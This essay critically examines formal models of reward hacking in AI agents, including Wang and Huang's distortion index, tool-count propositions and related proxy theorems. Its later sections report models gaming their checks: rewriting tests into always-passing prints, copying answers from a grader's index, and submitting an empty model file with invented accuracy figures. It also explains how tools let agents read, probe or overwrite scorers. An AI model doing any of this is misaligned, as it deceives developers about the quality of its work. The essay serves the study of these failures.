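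Reward units cause a related problem, because a fixed threshold of 1 means nothing until the rewards and the true weights are on a common scale. If λ is 1, doubling every reward weight doubles every D without changing the agent's choices. Reward units also differ widely in practice. In the paper on *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) compared two reward models on the same kinds of task. The average gap between a preferred and a rejected answer was 4.5 to 9.4 points in one model and 0.02 to 0.10 in the other.

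Dividing each D by μ/μᶠᴮ would fix the corollary, but the result would depend on the weights of every dimension, including any the developers forgot to list. Proposition 1 is unaffected, because uncovered dimensions have the lowest D wherever the line falls.

The index also doesn't rank dimensions by the effort they get, unless their true weights are equal. Suppose security has a true weight of 3 and a reward weight of 0, while tidy formatting has a true weight of 1 and a reward weight of 1. With λ at 0.5, security has a D of 0.5 and formatting a D of 1, but security still gets 69% of the effort because its true weight is so much higher. With the square-root production function, D does rank dimensions by the ratio of the agent's effort to the first-best effort. Formatting gets about three times its first-best share, and security about three quarters. This ranking is useful, but weaker than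 the one the corollary claims.

### Measuring the weights in advance

A tool in Nadaf's library is named after the distortion index but computes a different quantity. It takes a set of test pairs, each labelled with the dimensions it checks, and measures how well the reward model tells the better answer from the worse. It then gives each dimension a number from 0, for the best-covered one, to 1, for one that nothing covers. The formula contains neither the true weights nor λ. Its scale is also reversed, since a high value indicates neglect while a high D in Wang and Huang's paper indicates excess.

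To test the idea properly, Nadaf proposes deliberately leaving one dimension out of a reward model's training, computing the index, training a language model against that reward, and checking whether the predicted dimension gets worse. The paper lists this among experiments not yet run.

Its other results suggest caution about inferring reward weights from a network's internals. In one reward model, the internal direction representing agreement pointed towards higher reward more strongly than the directions for the other five concepts Nadaf examined. But the same model gave lower scores to flattering agreement with false claims. Nadaf attributes this to the model rewarding substantive agreement and penalising flattery. The scoring test used only two pairs of answers, so it proves little by itself, but the two methods would have given opposite signs for a single agreement weight rᵢ.

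More seriously, the weights can change during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, distinguish the answers that developers use to examine a reward model from the answers a trained model produces. The reward's dependence on length, for example, can differ between the two sets. They prove that developers cannot determine from any score computed only on the first set whether removing a bias has succeeded, has moved the problem to another feature or has gone too far. Wang and Huang's own version of the index for more general rewards has the same problem. It uses the slopes at the agent's final position, so developers would need to know where training ends before they could compute the index that is supposed to predict it.

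### One score can cover everything

The argument so far assumes that evaluation covers only some of the dimensions. One could object that a single judge can look at everything the agent did and grade it as a whole, without a list of dimensions.

Wang and Huang reply that such a judge returns one number, so the agent gets one dimension of feedback and K is 1 however sophisticated the judge is. The agent can improve only in the direction that raises the score fastest, and everything at right angles to that direction is uncontrolled. They appeal to the data processing inequality, a theorem that rules out gaining information by processing a signal. One number cannot carry the separate values of N qualities. They argue that the judge would have to return more numbers to do better, which would bring back the work of evaluating each dimension.

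Suppose, however, that the judge's number is W, the true quality. K is still 1 by this count, because W is a single number. But each reward weight and each effective weight now equals the true weight, so the cosine is 1 and the agent divides its effort exactly as the principal would. The agent never learns the separate qualities and doesn't need to, because it only has to find changes that raise W. The direction that raises W fastest is the one the principal wants, and the principal is indifferent to small steps at right angles to it.

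The reply also conflicts with the model it defends. In the second axiom, R combines all the covered dimensions into one sum. If a single output always meant K = 1, such a sum could not cover more than one dimension. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a common reward that covers several. An AI judge marks each of K criteria as met or unmet in one call, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The language model trains on this one number, and meeting any criterion raises it.

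Adding outputs to an evaluation does not always improve it. If the evaluation covers all three of the billing company's qualities but gives security a reward weight of 5 and the others 1, the effective weights at λ = 0.5 are 3 for security and 1 for each of the others. The agent then attains 87% of the first best, compared with 96% when security had no reward. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes evaluators that return as many numbers as true quality has dimensions, and still allows for a gap between those numbers and true quality.

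Leaving out a dimension matters because it sets that dimension's weight to zero, which is one of many ways to get a weight wrong. K < N is almost always true, since anyone who divides quality finely enough will find some part that isn't scored. How much the omission matters depends on the value of what was left out. If the unscored part is worth a tenth as much as each of two others, an agent with λ at 0.5 attains 99.9% of the first best.

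Wang and colleagues at Fudan make a similar argument about compression. In their Proxy Compression Hypothesis, reward hacking arises partly because training reduces complex human aims to a simple score, so that very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, get the same mark. But in their notation the true objective is also a single number that depends on many features, so it must also give some different answers the same value. This does no harm when the answers are equally good. The fabricated proof is a problem because it gets the same score as a better answer.

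So the holistic judge would work if its weights were right, but existing judges fall well short of that. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the AI judges preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. This is good evidence that the judges' weights are misdirected, and it would still be good evidence if they gave a separate mark for every quality.

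### A gap above zero and a principal who stands still

Proposition 1 also requires λ to be above zero, which Wang and Huang state but don't derive. The condition is plausible for any model trained on a score, since the training would have been pointless if it hadn't made the model respond to the score. But λ can be above zero and still be very small. In the billing example, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the loss from about 0.1% of the first best to 0.5%, so an equilibrium of this kind can be permanent and still hardly worth fixing.

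The value of λ for real models has to be measured, and it probably depends on how developers train them. *EvalSafetyGap* cites results from a benchmark for reward hacking with tools, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and a sibling trained further with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. These are rates of one kind of misbehaviour, not values of λ, and the survey calls them suggestive. Still, such a large difference within one family of models is hard to reconcile with a gap that is fixed regardless of training.

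"Equilibrium" is too strong a word for Wang and Huang's model, because only the agent makes a choice. Proposition 1 therefore describes one party's best response, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the principal also sets the incentive. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* similarly takes the level of checking as given, but acknowledges that a full treatment would let the principal choose it. Wang and Huang's result shows that an agent will keep exploiting an evaluation that nobody changes, but not whether a principal who could respond would leave it unchanged.

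Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when the principal does intervene. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a reward model and subtracted points for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its results on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

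Wang and Huang's model predicts part of this. In the model, reducing one reward weight frees effort for everything else, including features the developers weren't watching. But that should include accuracy, which fell. In real training, the qualities probably interfere with one another in ways that a simple division of effort leaves out.

### A shortfall is not a decline

According to Proposition 1, the agent's work falls short of an ideal, but this doesn't imply that true quality will decline as the score rises.

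In the worked example, true quality is 2√B |w| cos θ. The weights determine the angle, so with fixed weights a larger budget always raises true quality. With λ at 0.5, the billing agent produces 3.33 units of value on a budget of 1, against a first best of 3.46, and 6.67 units on a budget of 4, against 6.93. A larger budget also raises true quality under other production functions with diminishing returns, as long as every dimension gets some effort, because the agent puts some of the extra effort into each dimension and quality rises on all of them.

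More training could lower true quality if it raised λ. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the attained share from 96% to 86%, and the agent would need a budget about 27% larger to make up the difference. But Wang and Huang take λ as given, and Proposition 1 doesn't describe how training changes it.

Other models produce a decline in true reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) considers training on two rewards at once, where the true objective gives 90% of the weight to the primary reward and 10% to the other. The language model first learns the better action, and true reward rises. It then shifts to an action that satisfies the easier reward, and true reward falls towards 0.19, although the better action would have earned 0.83. The decline results from how training unfolds over time, which a model with a single division of effort does not represent.

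Later papers have not always distinguished the two claims. Akhbari cites Wang and Huang's proof of underinvestment alongside other works on reward hacking, then summarizes their shared finding as "the gap widens with pressure". If pressure means a larger budget, the shortfall in the billing example does widen, from 0.13 to 0.26 as the budget quadruples, but the value the company receives also doubles. *EvalSafetyGap* cites accounts based on finite evaluation more narrowly, to explain why an agent with no malicious intent can keep neglecting dimensions that the evaluation omits.

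## What the argument leaves open to repair

Wang and Huang's proof allows the neglect to be very small, and they advise developers to widen coverage and reduce λ instead of trying to eliminate hacking. Other general results on proxies can look more pessimistic, but each depends on conditions that developers can sometimes change.

### When a proxy cannot mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if they rank some pair of those policies in opposite orders. If a proxy and the true reward are unhackable, no change of policy within the set that raises the proxy can lower the true reward.

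Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out if they are worth no more in total than any single thing that remains.

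This safety disappears if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning the attic one day in ten and doing nothing else scores 0.1 on the first proxy and is worth 0.1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0 on that proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy now ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that on any rich set of policies, meaning one that contains some policy together with every small adjustment of its probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them values every policy the same. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If the weights of two such sums point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds when we consider only policies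 that score close to the maximum, because that set is also rich.

On a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy almost always exists. The original theorem required only that at least two policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one straight line. Along a line, a reward function can only rise, fall or stay constant, so two non-constant rewards that disagree must rank the policies in opposite orders. The theorem has limited practical use because its proof finds the proxy by gradually altering the true reward until two policies tie, so a designer would already need to know the true reward.

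A guarantee that covers very few policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best under a repaired proxy. If the best policy beats the reference policy on the proxy, it does no worse than the reference policy on the true reward.

Hackability is different from falling short of the first best. A robot that makes all-or-nothing choices can get full marks on the unhackable proxy and still leave the kitchen dirty. The billing company's tests are hackable, yet in Wang and Huang's model a larger budget still raises true quality. If a proxy is hackable, some change in behavior would raise the proxy score and lower the true reward, but training may never produce that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, and that hackability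 is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### When neglect becomes ruin

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a harsher conclusion from a model in which the agent can use up existing things of value. The principal cares about several attributes of the world, and the agent's objective leaves out at least one. Physical limits force trade-offs between the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum level. If the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because the agent could convert any excess into something that earns reward.

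In their example, the designers of a recommendation system value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diverse content and community well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, in that order, for a total of 16, and the agent's objective covers only revenue and engagement. If none of the four can fall below zero, the agent ends with about 7.1 on each of those two and nothing on the others, for a total of 14.1, which leaves the designers worse off than before the agent began.

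The floors limit this loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove when lowering the floors can make the loss arbitrarily large: for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set.

Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, whose sum can't exceed 0, and the agent earns reward only for x. If utility is x + y, the agent can push x to 100 and y to −100 while utility stays at 0. The states with that utility extend without limit, so the condition fails. If utility is instead −e^(−x) − e^(−y), it falls from −2 when both attributes are 0 to about −148 when x is 5 and y is −5. Each further loss of y lowers utility by more, while each further gain in x raises it by less, so the condition holds.

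Wang and Huang's agent can't do this kind of damage. It may put no effort into security, but it can't remove security that the program already has, and no quality can fall below zero. It also gives some weight to the principal's aims unless λ is 1, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent gives them none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is the better guide to an agent that can alter a company's live systems.

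Their theorem also assumes a fixed proxy. They show that if the principal can replace the proxy at regular intervals as conditions change, the agent can produce value, at least in theory, even under adversarial assumptions about its behaviour.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in about a fifth of their simulations, and they explain this geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rewards rise at first. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which may lower the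 true reward.

A small example shows how the true reward can rise and then fall while the proxy keeps rising. Let an agent do two things, in amounts x and y, neither below zero. The true reward is x, the proxy is x + y, and the agent's limits require 2x + y to be at most 3. Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase x and y equally until both are 1. The true reward is then 1 and the proxy is 2. The agent has now reached its limit, but giving up one unit of x makes room for two units of y, so it can still raise the proxy by swapping x for y. It ends with x at 0 and y at 3, which brings the proxy to 3 and the true reward back to 0.

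If the limit is x + 2y ≤ 3, the agent swaps y for x instead, and the true reward keeps rising until it reaches 3. The two rewards are the same in both cases, so the angle between them doesn't determine whether a fall occurs. Wang and Huang's model has no such fall because a larger budget moves the limits outward, whereas here the limits stay fixed while training pushes harder against them.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a developer who knows that the angle is at most θ. For each step, the developer divides the gain in the proxy by the distance the policy moves. Training should stop before the first step where this ratio is less than sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the vector's length is √2, so the cutoff is 1. The first stretch gains 1.41 per unit of distance and the slide only 0.45, so training stops with the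 true reward at its peak.

The developer can't tell from the proxy alone which limit applies, so the rule must also stop training there under the other limit, where continuing would have tripled the true reward. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. If the true angle is larger than the developer believes, the rule can fail to prevent a fall.

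### Changing weights, coverage and aims

In Wang and Huang's model, developers can move the equilibrium in several ways. In the billing example, where the tests reward correctness and speed but not security, the company gets 96% of the first best when λ is 0.5. Reducing λ raises this share, and halving both reward weights raises it to 98.5%. If the company instead gives security the same weight as the other two, it gets 100%.

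The gain from halving the reward weights suggests that the formal model omits a benefit of scoring. As the weights approach zero, the agent's effective weights become proportional to the true ones, so under the formal model the company would do best by giving the score almost no weight. In practice, training on a score is part of how an AI learns to repair programs. The formal model includes the harm a score does but not this benefit, so developers can't use it to decide how strongly to reward measured work.

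Wang and Huang also claim, as Corollary 2, that wider coverage and better-internalised aims are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. They write this as

∂²L/∂κ∂λ > 0

Here L is the value lost compared with the first best, and κ is the share of dimensions that the evaluation doesn't cover. The paper gives an intuition for the claim but no proof.

Wang and Huang's inequality contradicts part of their intuition, the claim that coverage has high value when λ is low. If the inequality holds, raising λ does more damage when coverage is poor, so widening coverage helps more when λ is high. Reducing λ and widening coverage are therefore substitutes, since developers gain less from wider coverage once they have reduced λ. In the billing example, adding security to the tests gains the company about 14 percentage points when λ is 0.9, 4 points when it is 0.5 and 0.1 points when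 it is 0.1.

The inequality can also fail. One example has ten equally valued qualities, the same square-root production function as before, and an evaluation that rewards each covered quality at its true worth.

| Qualities covered | Loss when λ is 0.1 | Loss when λ is 0.5 | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.05% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.0 |
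| 1 | 0.05% | 3.5% | 3.5 |

The inequality requires the values in the last column to keep growing as coverage falls, but they shrink when coverage falls from two qualities to one. When the evaluation covers only one quality, the other nine still get effort in the right proportions to one another. Covering a second gives the agent another quality to favour, and with λ at 0.5 the loss rises from 3.5% to 5.1%. Corollary 2 therefore doesn't establish that developers should work on coverage and internalised aims together, though they may still be right to do so.

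### Weaker optimisation

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that developers who give very capable agents a fixed objective that rewards only outcomes must limit those agents. Their baseline is an agent that acts without information about its environment or the principal's preferences, and so achieves little but does little harm. For a fully optimising agent to stay above a chosen safety threshold, the proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. D grows with the gap between the threshold and the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. For each outcome, a capable agent aiming for it has some average chance of bringing it about, and p is the highest of these chances.

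Suppose p is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5, and pursuing an arbitrary goal is worth 0.01 after allowing for its variability. D is then about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. The requirement becomes impractical only if safe outcomes are so rare that identifying even one takes a vast amount of information. Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for a coding agent, multiplied by millions or billions of contingencies. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no clue to the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption for groups of equally good outcomes, but leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

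They also give a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However tight the limit on how much information a proxy can carry, some proxy within that limit, optimised to some level, beats the uninformed baseline. The theorem requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. It doesn't identify the right proxy or level.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tie the limit to how far developers trust the proxy. They start with a reference policy and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across its behaviour. They then train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that fits this assumption. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward, its improvement over the reference policy is at least

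rP − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference, and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved from the reference. If r is 0.6, P is 2 and χ² is 5, the agent will improve by at least 0.4. If it moves further to get the same proxy reward, so that χ² is 13, the formula gives −1.2 and the agent may do worse than the reference.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic response, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and the training of a language model, with five runs of each. The method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that penalises distance from the reference policy, and remained competitive on true reward. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that the reference policy never takes, because the correlation carries no information about them. Developers also have to guess r. Liu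 and colleagues searched for the value that gave the best worst-case result in each task, and the values they found ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

### Giving honest work a chance

These methods leave the agent's task unchanged. Two experiments from 2026 instead changed how easily an agent could succeed honestly, or what options it had when it could not.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it.

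From the first training step, the models tried to rewrite the tests in many of their answers, but they usually wrote new tests that their own programs failed. After about ten steps, they turned to solving the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests and replaced them with print statements that always passed. Wu and Tang call this pattern a rebound, and it appeared in both models across five random seeds.

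Wu and Tang then varied how much honest reward was available. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never rebounded, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. They also limited how many correct answers out of 256 attempts could influence each update. As they cut the limit from 50 to 10, the rebound came sooner in both models. Developers may therefore be able to prevent some hacking by matching task difficulty to the model's ability.

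Wu and Tang's remedy penalizes signs of shortcuts in the model's internal activity. They used pairs of sentences about taking or avoiding shortcuts to find a direction in that activity associated with shortcuts, then reduced the reward of answers that scored above average on it. This cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9%, while a penalty from an AI judge cut it to 31.6%. Withholding write access during training worked much better. A model trained that way hacked 2.5% of the time when later given access, and solved 15.2% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.0% under the remedy. Wu and Tang agree that restricting permissions is generally simpler, and describe their setup as a way to study hacking.

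Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight leading models nine problems whose tests rejected some valid solutions or contained wrong data. Each model had hacked at least 8% of the time in an initial screening. Some runs included a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, some a written policy against hacking, and some both. Each combination had 360 runs.

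The models hacked in 23.6% of runs without the tool or the policy, 15.0% with the tool alone, 9.7% with the policy alone and 5.3% with both. Six models stopped hacking entirely when they had both, and two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. The models solved about as many problems as before, and 153 of their 154 reports identified the real fault.

Nobody retrained the models or gave them points for reporting. In Wang and Huang's terms, the agents already put some weight on the principal's aims, and the tool gave them a better way to act on those aims. But the prompt also told the models that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the advice. Gomez counted any edit to the test files as hacking, even in the 70 runs where the model also submitted a correct solution, so the rates measure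 how the models behaved more than how much damage they did.

### Whether trained models pursue reward

A more basic objection is that a trained model may not pursue reward at all. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued this in the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour. The resulting model has habits and perhaps goals, but reward need not be one of those goals. If the billing agent never tries to skip the tests during training, reward never strengthens that behaviour, however many points it would have earned.

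Wang and Huang reply in advance that their agent only has to behave as if it were maximising a mix of the score and the principal's aims. They cite the economist Milton Friedman, who judged economic models by how well they predict, whether or not people really reason that way. They also propose a test in which researchers would vary an agent's budget and how much of it each kind of effort uses, then check whether its choices are consistent, meaning that it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the choices pass, some objective exists that would explain them.

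This answers the complaint that models don't consciously seek points, but the test is too weak for Wang and Huang's purpose. It can show that an agent behaves as if it had some objective, while their results assume a specific one, λR + (1 − λ)W. An agent that cared only about tidy code could pass. Even an objective that fits an agent's past choices may not predict what it will do when it meets a new exploit, and Turner's view differs most from theirs on such cases.

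Wu and Tang gave every model write access to the tests during evaluation, but only some had been trained with it. Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time after training with write access and 2.5% after training without it. For Llama, the figures were 78.9% and 1.9%. If the models trained without access generally pursued the score, they should have used the access once they had it, so the results fit Turner's account better. The results could also mean that small models are bad at spotting or using the opportunity without practice.

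## How tools change the incentive

Wu and Tang's models learned to hack through one permission, the right to rewrite the tests. Wang and Huang claim more generally that hacking gets worse as the number of tools grows, whatever the tools do. They present this as a theorem, Proposition 2.

### Counting tools and pairs

The proposition adds a fifth axiom to the four behind Proposition 1. If an agent has T tools that it can combine, the number of quality dimensions is at least

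N(T) = T + α · T(T − 1)/2

Each tool adds one dimension, whether the agent uses it correctly. T tools form T(T − 1)/2 pairs, and a fraction α of these pairs interact in a way that matters. Each interacting pair adds another dimension, such as whether one tool's output is suitable input for the other. Wang and Huang require α to be a constant above zero. They argue that if it were zero, the tools would be independent and an agent would gain nothing from having several.

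*ToolSpace* (2026), a method for building practice environments for agents, distinguishes three kinds of link between one tool call and the next. The billing agent could meet all three. If the agent searches the code for the word "cents" and opens the file that the search returned, the second call uses data from the first. If it edits that file and then runs the tests on it, the second call depends on the change made by the first. In the third kind, a command fails and the agent gets the job done with a different tool. An agent can use each tool properly and still get the link wrong, for example by running the tests before it saves the edit.

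Wang and Huang assume that evaluating each dimension uses at least a fixed amount c of the developers' budget, so a total budget of C(T) covers at most C(T)/c dimensions. The number of dimensions grows at least as fast as T², so coverage tends to zero if C(T) grows more slowly than T². This part of the proof is correct.

Suppose half of all pairs of tools interact and developers have the resources to evaluate three dimensions per tool. Coverage is then at most 12/(T + 3), where T is the number of tools. It can be complete for up to nine tools, but it is at most 92% with 10 tools, 23% with 50 and 12% with 100.

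Wang and Huang expect evaluation budgets to grow slowly because testing a new tool takes much more work than adding it. A developer can connect the 101st tool with a short piece of software, as with the second, but then has 100 new pairs of tools to check. They write that no one has observed evaluation spending on a deployed system grow with the square of the number of tools.

### Do most pairs matter?

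A constant α means that the thousandth tool interacts with the same fraction of the others as the tenth. This is plausible for a small set of tools that developers have chosen to work well together. For example, a coding agent that can search, read, edit and run files will use almost any two of these abilities in sequence.

Large collections are much sparser. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gathered 50,011 tools from public catalogues and had several language models vote on whether the tools in each pair depended on each other. This produced 147,503 links, counting each direction separately. The collection has about 1.25 billion pairs, so α is at most 0.012%. About a third of the tools have no links. *SkillGraph* (2026) maps the order in which agents used tools in 49,831 successful runs. Its 4,988 tools have 39,034 directed links, which connect at most 0.3% of the pairs.

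The first of these collections has about three links per tool and the second about eight. If that number stays roughly steady as a collection grows, the number of dimensions rises in proportion to the number of tools, and an evaluation budget that grows at the same rate can keep up. With one dimension for each tool and one for each link, Yue and colleagues' collection has 197,514 dimensions. Evaluating three dimensions per tool would cover 76% of them. With α at 0.5, the same number of evaluations would cover 0.02%.

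The link counts probably understate the interactions, because tools can interfere with each other without depending on each other. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* gives an example from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Microsoft's team of agents could already reach the site through a web browser and work on the code through a command line, and a special GitHub tool would give it a third way to do the same jobs. But switching to another version of the code in the browser does not switch it on the command line, so the agents can end up disagreeing about which version they are working on. Microsoft also surveyed 1,470 servers that offer tools to AI agents and found 775 tools whose names clashed with another tool's, including "search", which appeared on 32 servers.

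The same survey suggests that few agents are near the limit in Wang and Huang's theorem. Most of the servers offered four tools or fewer, and OpenAI advised developers to give a model fewer than 20 at a time. But an agent can connect to several servers, and 20 tools are enough to reduce coverage to 52% in the example where α is 0.5.

### Counting dimensions without weighing them

The fifth axiom concerns only the number of dimensions, not their value. In the example, an agent with 100 tools has 2,575 dimensions, 100 for single tools and 2,475 for pairs. Suppose the evaluation covers all the single-tool dimensions and 200 of the pairs, which is 12% of the total, and rewards each at its true worth. With λ at 0.9 and the square-root production function used earlier, the agent attains 58% of the first best if all the dimensions are equally valuable. With the same coverage, it attains 92% if each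 pair is worth a tenth as much as a single tool.

One check can also cover many pairs of tools. If the billing agent's search, edit and build tools combine wrongly, the Japanese invoices will probably show the wrong total. Comparing that total with the correct one catches the fault without identifying which pair caused it. Wang and Huang would count this check as one dimension of evaluation, but one number can reward every quality that affects it, as with the holistic judge.

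Software testers have long used single tests to cover many interactions at once. According to NIST, the American standards agency, one or two factors cause most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. This supports Wang and Huang's focus on pairs. However, the number of tests needed to cover all pairs grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. For example, ten on–off settings have 45 pairs and 180 combinations of paired values. Each test sets all ten and so covers 45 of these combinations. Six well-chosen tests cover all 180. NIST has produced test sets for more than 2,000 factors.

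The assumption of a fixed cost per dimension is therefore too pessimistic for ordinary faults. Reward hacking is harder to test for. The tester can set ten switches, but the agent decides which tools to use and in what order. A test also reveals a bad interaction only if someone can recognise the result as bad, and training steers the agent towards whatever the tests miss.

### Why lower coverage can mean a smaller loss

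If α stays constant and coverage falls towards zero, then according to part (c) of Proposition 2, distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage. The one-line proof relies on the "monotonicity of distortion in κ", the uncovered share, and cites Proposition 1 for this. But Proposition 1 compares an agent with the first best at a single level of coverage. It doesn't compare one level with another, and in the earlier example with ten qualities, the loss shrank when coverage fell from two qualities to one.

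The outcome depends on the reward weights. Suppose every dimension has a true weight of 1, λ is 0.9, and k is the share of dimensions covered. The share of first-best value the agent attains is again the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the agent's effective weights.

If each covered dimension keeps a reward weight of 1, its effective weight is 1 and that of an uncovered dimension is 0.1. The share attained is

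(0.1 + 0.9k) / √(0.01 + 0.99k)

Alternatively, the total reward weight could stay equal to the total true weight. The same points are then concentrated on fewer dimensions, so each covered one has a reward weight of 1/k. The effective weights average 1, their squares average 1 + λ²(1/k − 1), and the share attained is

1 / √(1 + λ²(1/k − 1))

| Coverage | Share attained if each covered dimension keeps its reward weight | Share attained if the total reward weight is constant |
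|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 74% |
| 10% | 58% | 35% |
| 1% | 77% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 4% |

With a constant weight per dimension, the agent does worst when coverage is about 9%, which the earlier example reaches at 129 tools. Adding tools beyond that point brings the agent closer to the first best. When a tenth of the dimensions are scored, the agent puts 92% of its effort into them. When one in a thousand is scored, that share falls to 9%, and the agent divides the rest evenly among the unscored dimensions, as the principal would. This example satisfies all five axioms, so part (c) does not follow from them.

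Wang and Huang write in their abstract that hacking becomes more severe "without bound". In absolute terms, this also depends on the reward weights. In the example with a budget of 1, the loss levels off at 486 units of value as tools are added if the weight per dimension is constant, but grows without limit if the total weight is constant. Even then, the principal receives more value with more tools, getting 11.0 of a possible 11.4 units with ten tools and 38.0 of a possible 101.5 with a hundred. This comparison overstates the benefit of the larger tool set because the model treats each new dimension as a new source of value, while many interactions between tools only add ways to fail.

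So the claim depends on the paper's unstated assumption that the total reward weight keeps pace with the total true weight. There is a good case for this assumption, because an agent that spends 91% of its effort on unscored work hardly follows the score, even if λ is nominally 0.9. Some training methods also rescale rewards. Yue and colleagues, for example, compare several attempts at the same task and divide the differences in each reward by their typical size. If a reward covers less but still distinguishes the attempts, its smaller raw size does not weaken its influence on training.

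At least one software library, Nadaf's, already implements the claim. It multiplies its estimate of neglect for each dimension by log₂(2^T/(T + 1) + 1), where T is the number of tools, and caps the result at 1. Nadaf calls the factor a heuristic. With ten tools the factor is 6.6, so any estimate above 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 1. The formula cannot represent cases where more tools reduce the loss.

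As a direct test, Wang and Huang propose giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. They predict that those qualities will get worse as the set of tools grows.

### Shortcuts that tools open

In Wang and Huang's count, a tool creates more work that may go unscored. Tools can also make it easier to earn points dishonestly on the work that is scored, either by reducing the effort a shortcut takes or by increasing the points it brings.

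Finding a stored answer mostly reduces the effort needed to earn a given score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must pick out certain records from a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in the task folder, found an index meant for the grader, and copied the answers from it in two calls. It would have earned the same points by doing the work. If an agent can't solve the task at all, however, a stored answer also raises its score from zero to full marks.

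Reading the scorer also reduces the effort needed to game it, because the agent learns which steps it can skip. In another of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program and inferred that it never opened the file containing the trained model. It submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures, which passed the automatic check. A separate recomputation on hidden data exposed the fraud.

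An agent that can't read the scorer may still be able to experiment on it. Suppose a guess about a weakness is right one time in 50. An agent with a single attempt will probably fail, but one that can make 100 independent attempts and see the results has an 87% chance of finding a weakness. Detailed feedback shortens the search further. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a checker's response revealed the structure of the tests and the expected values, which then appeared in the agent's solution.

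Write access to the scorer raises the payoff from gaming it, because the agent can get full marks for work of any quality. The Fudan survey by Wang and colleagues classifies rewriting tests and exploiting logs separately from hacks that only exploit a judge's preferences or blind spots.

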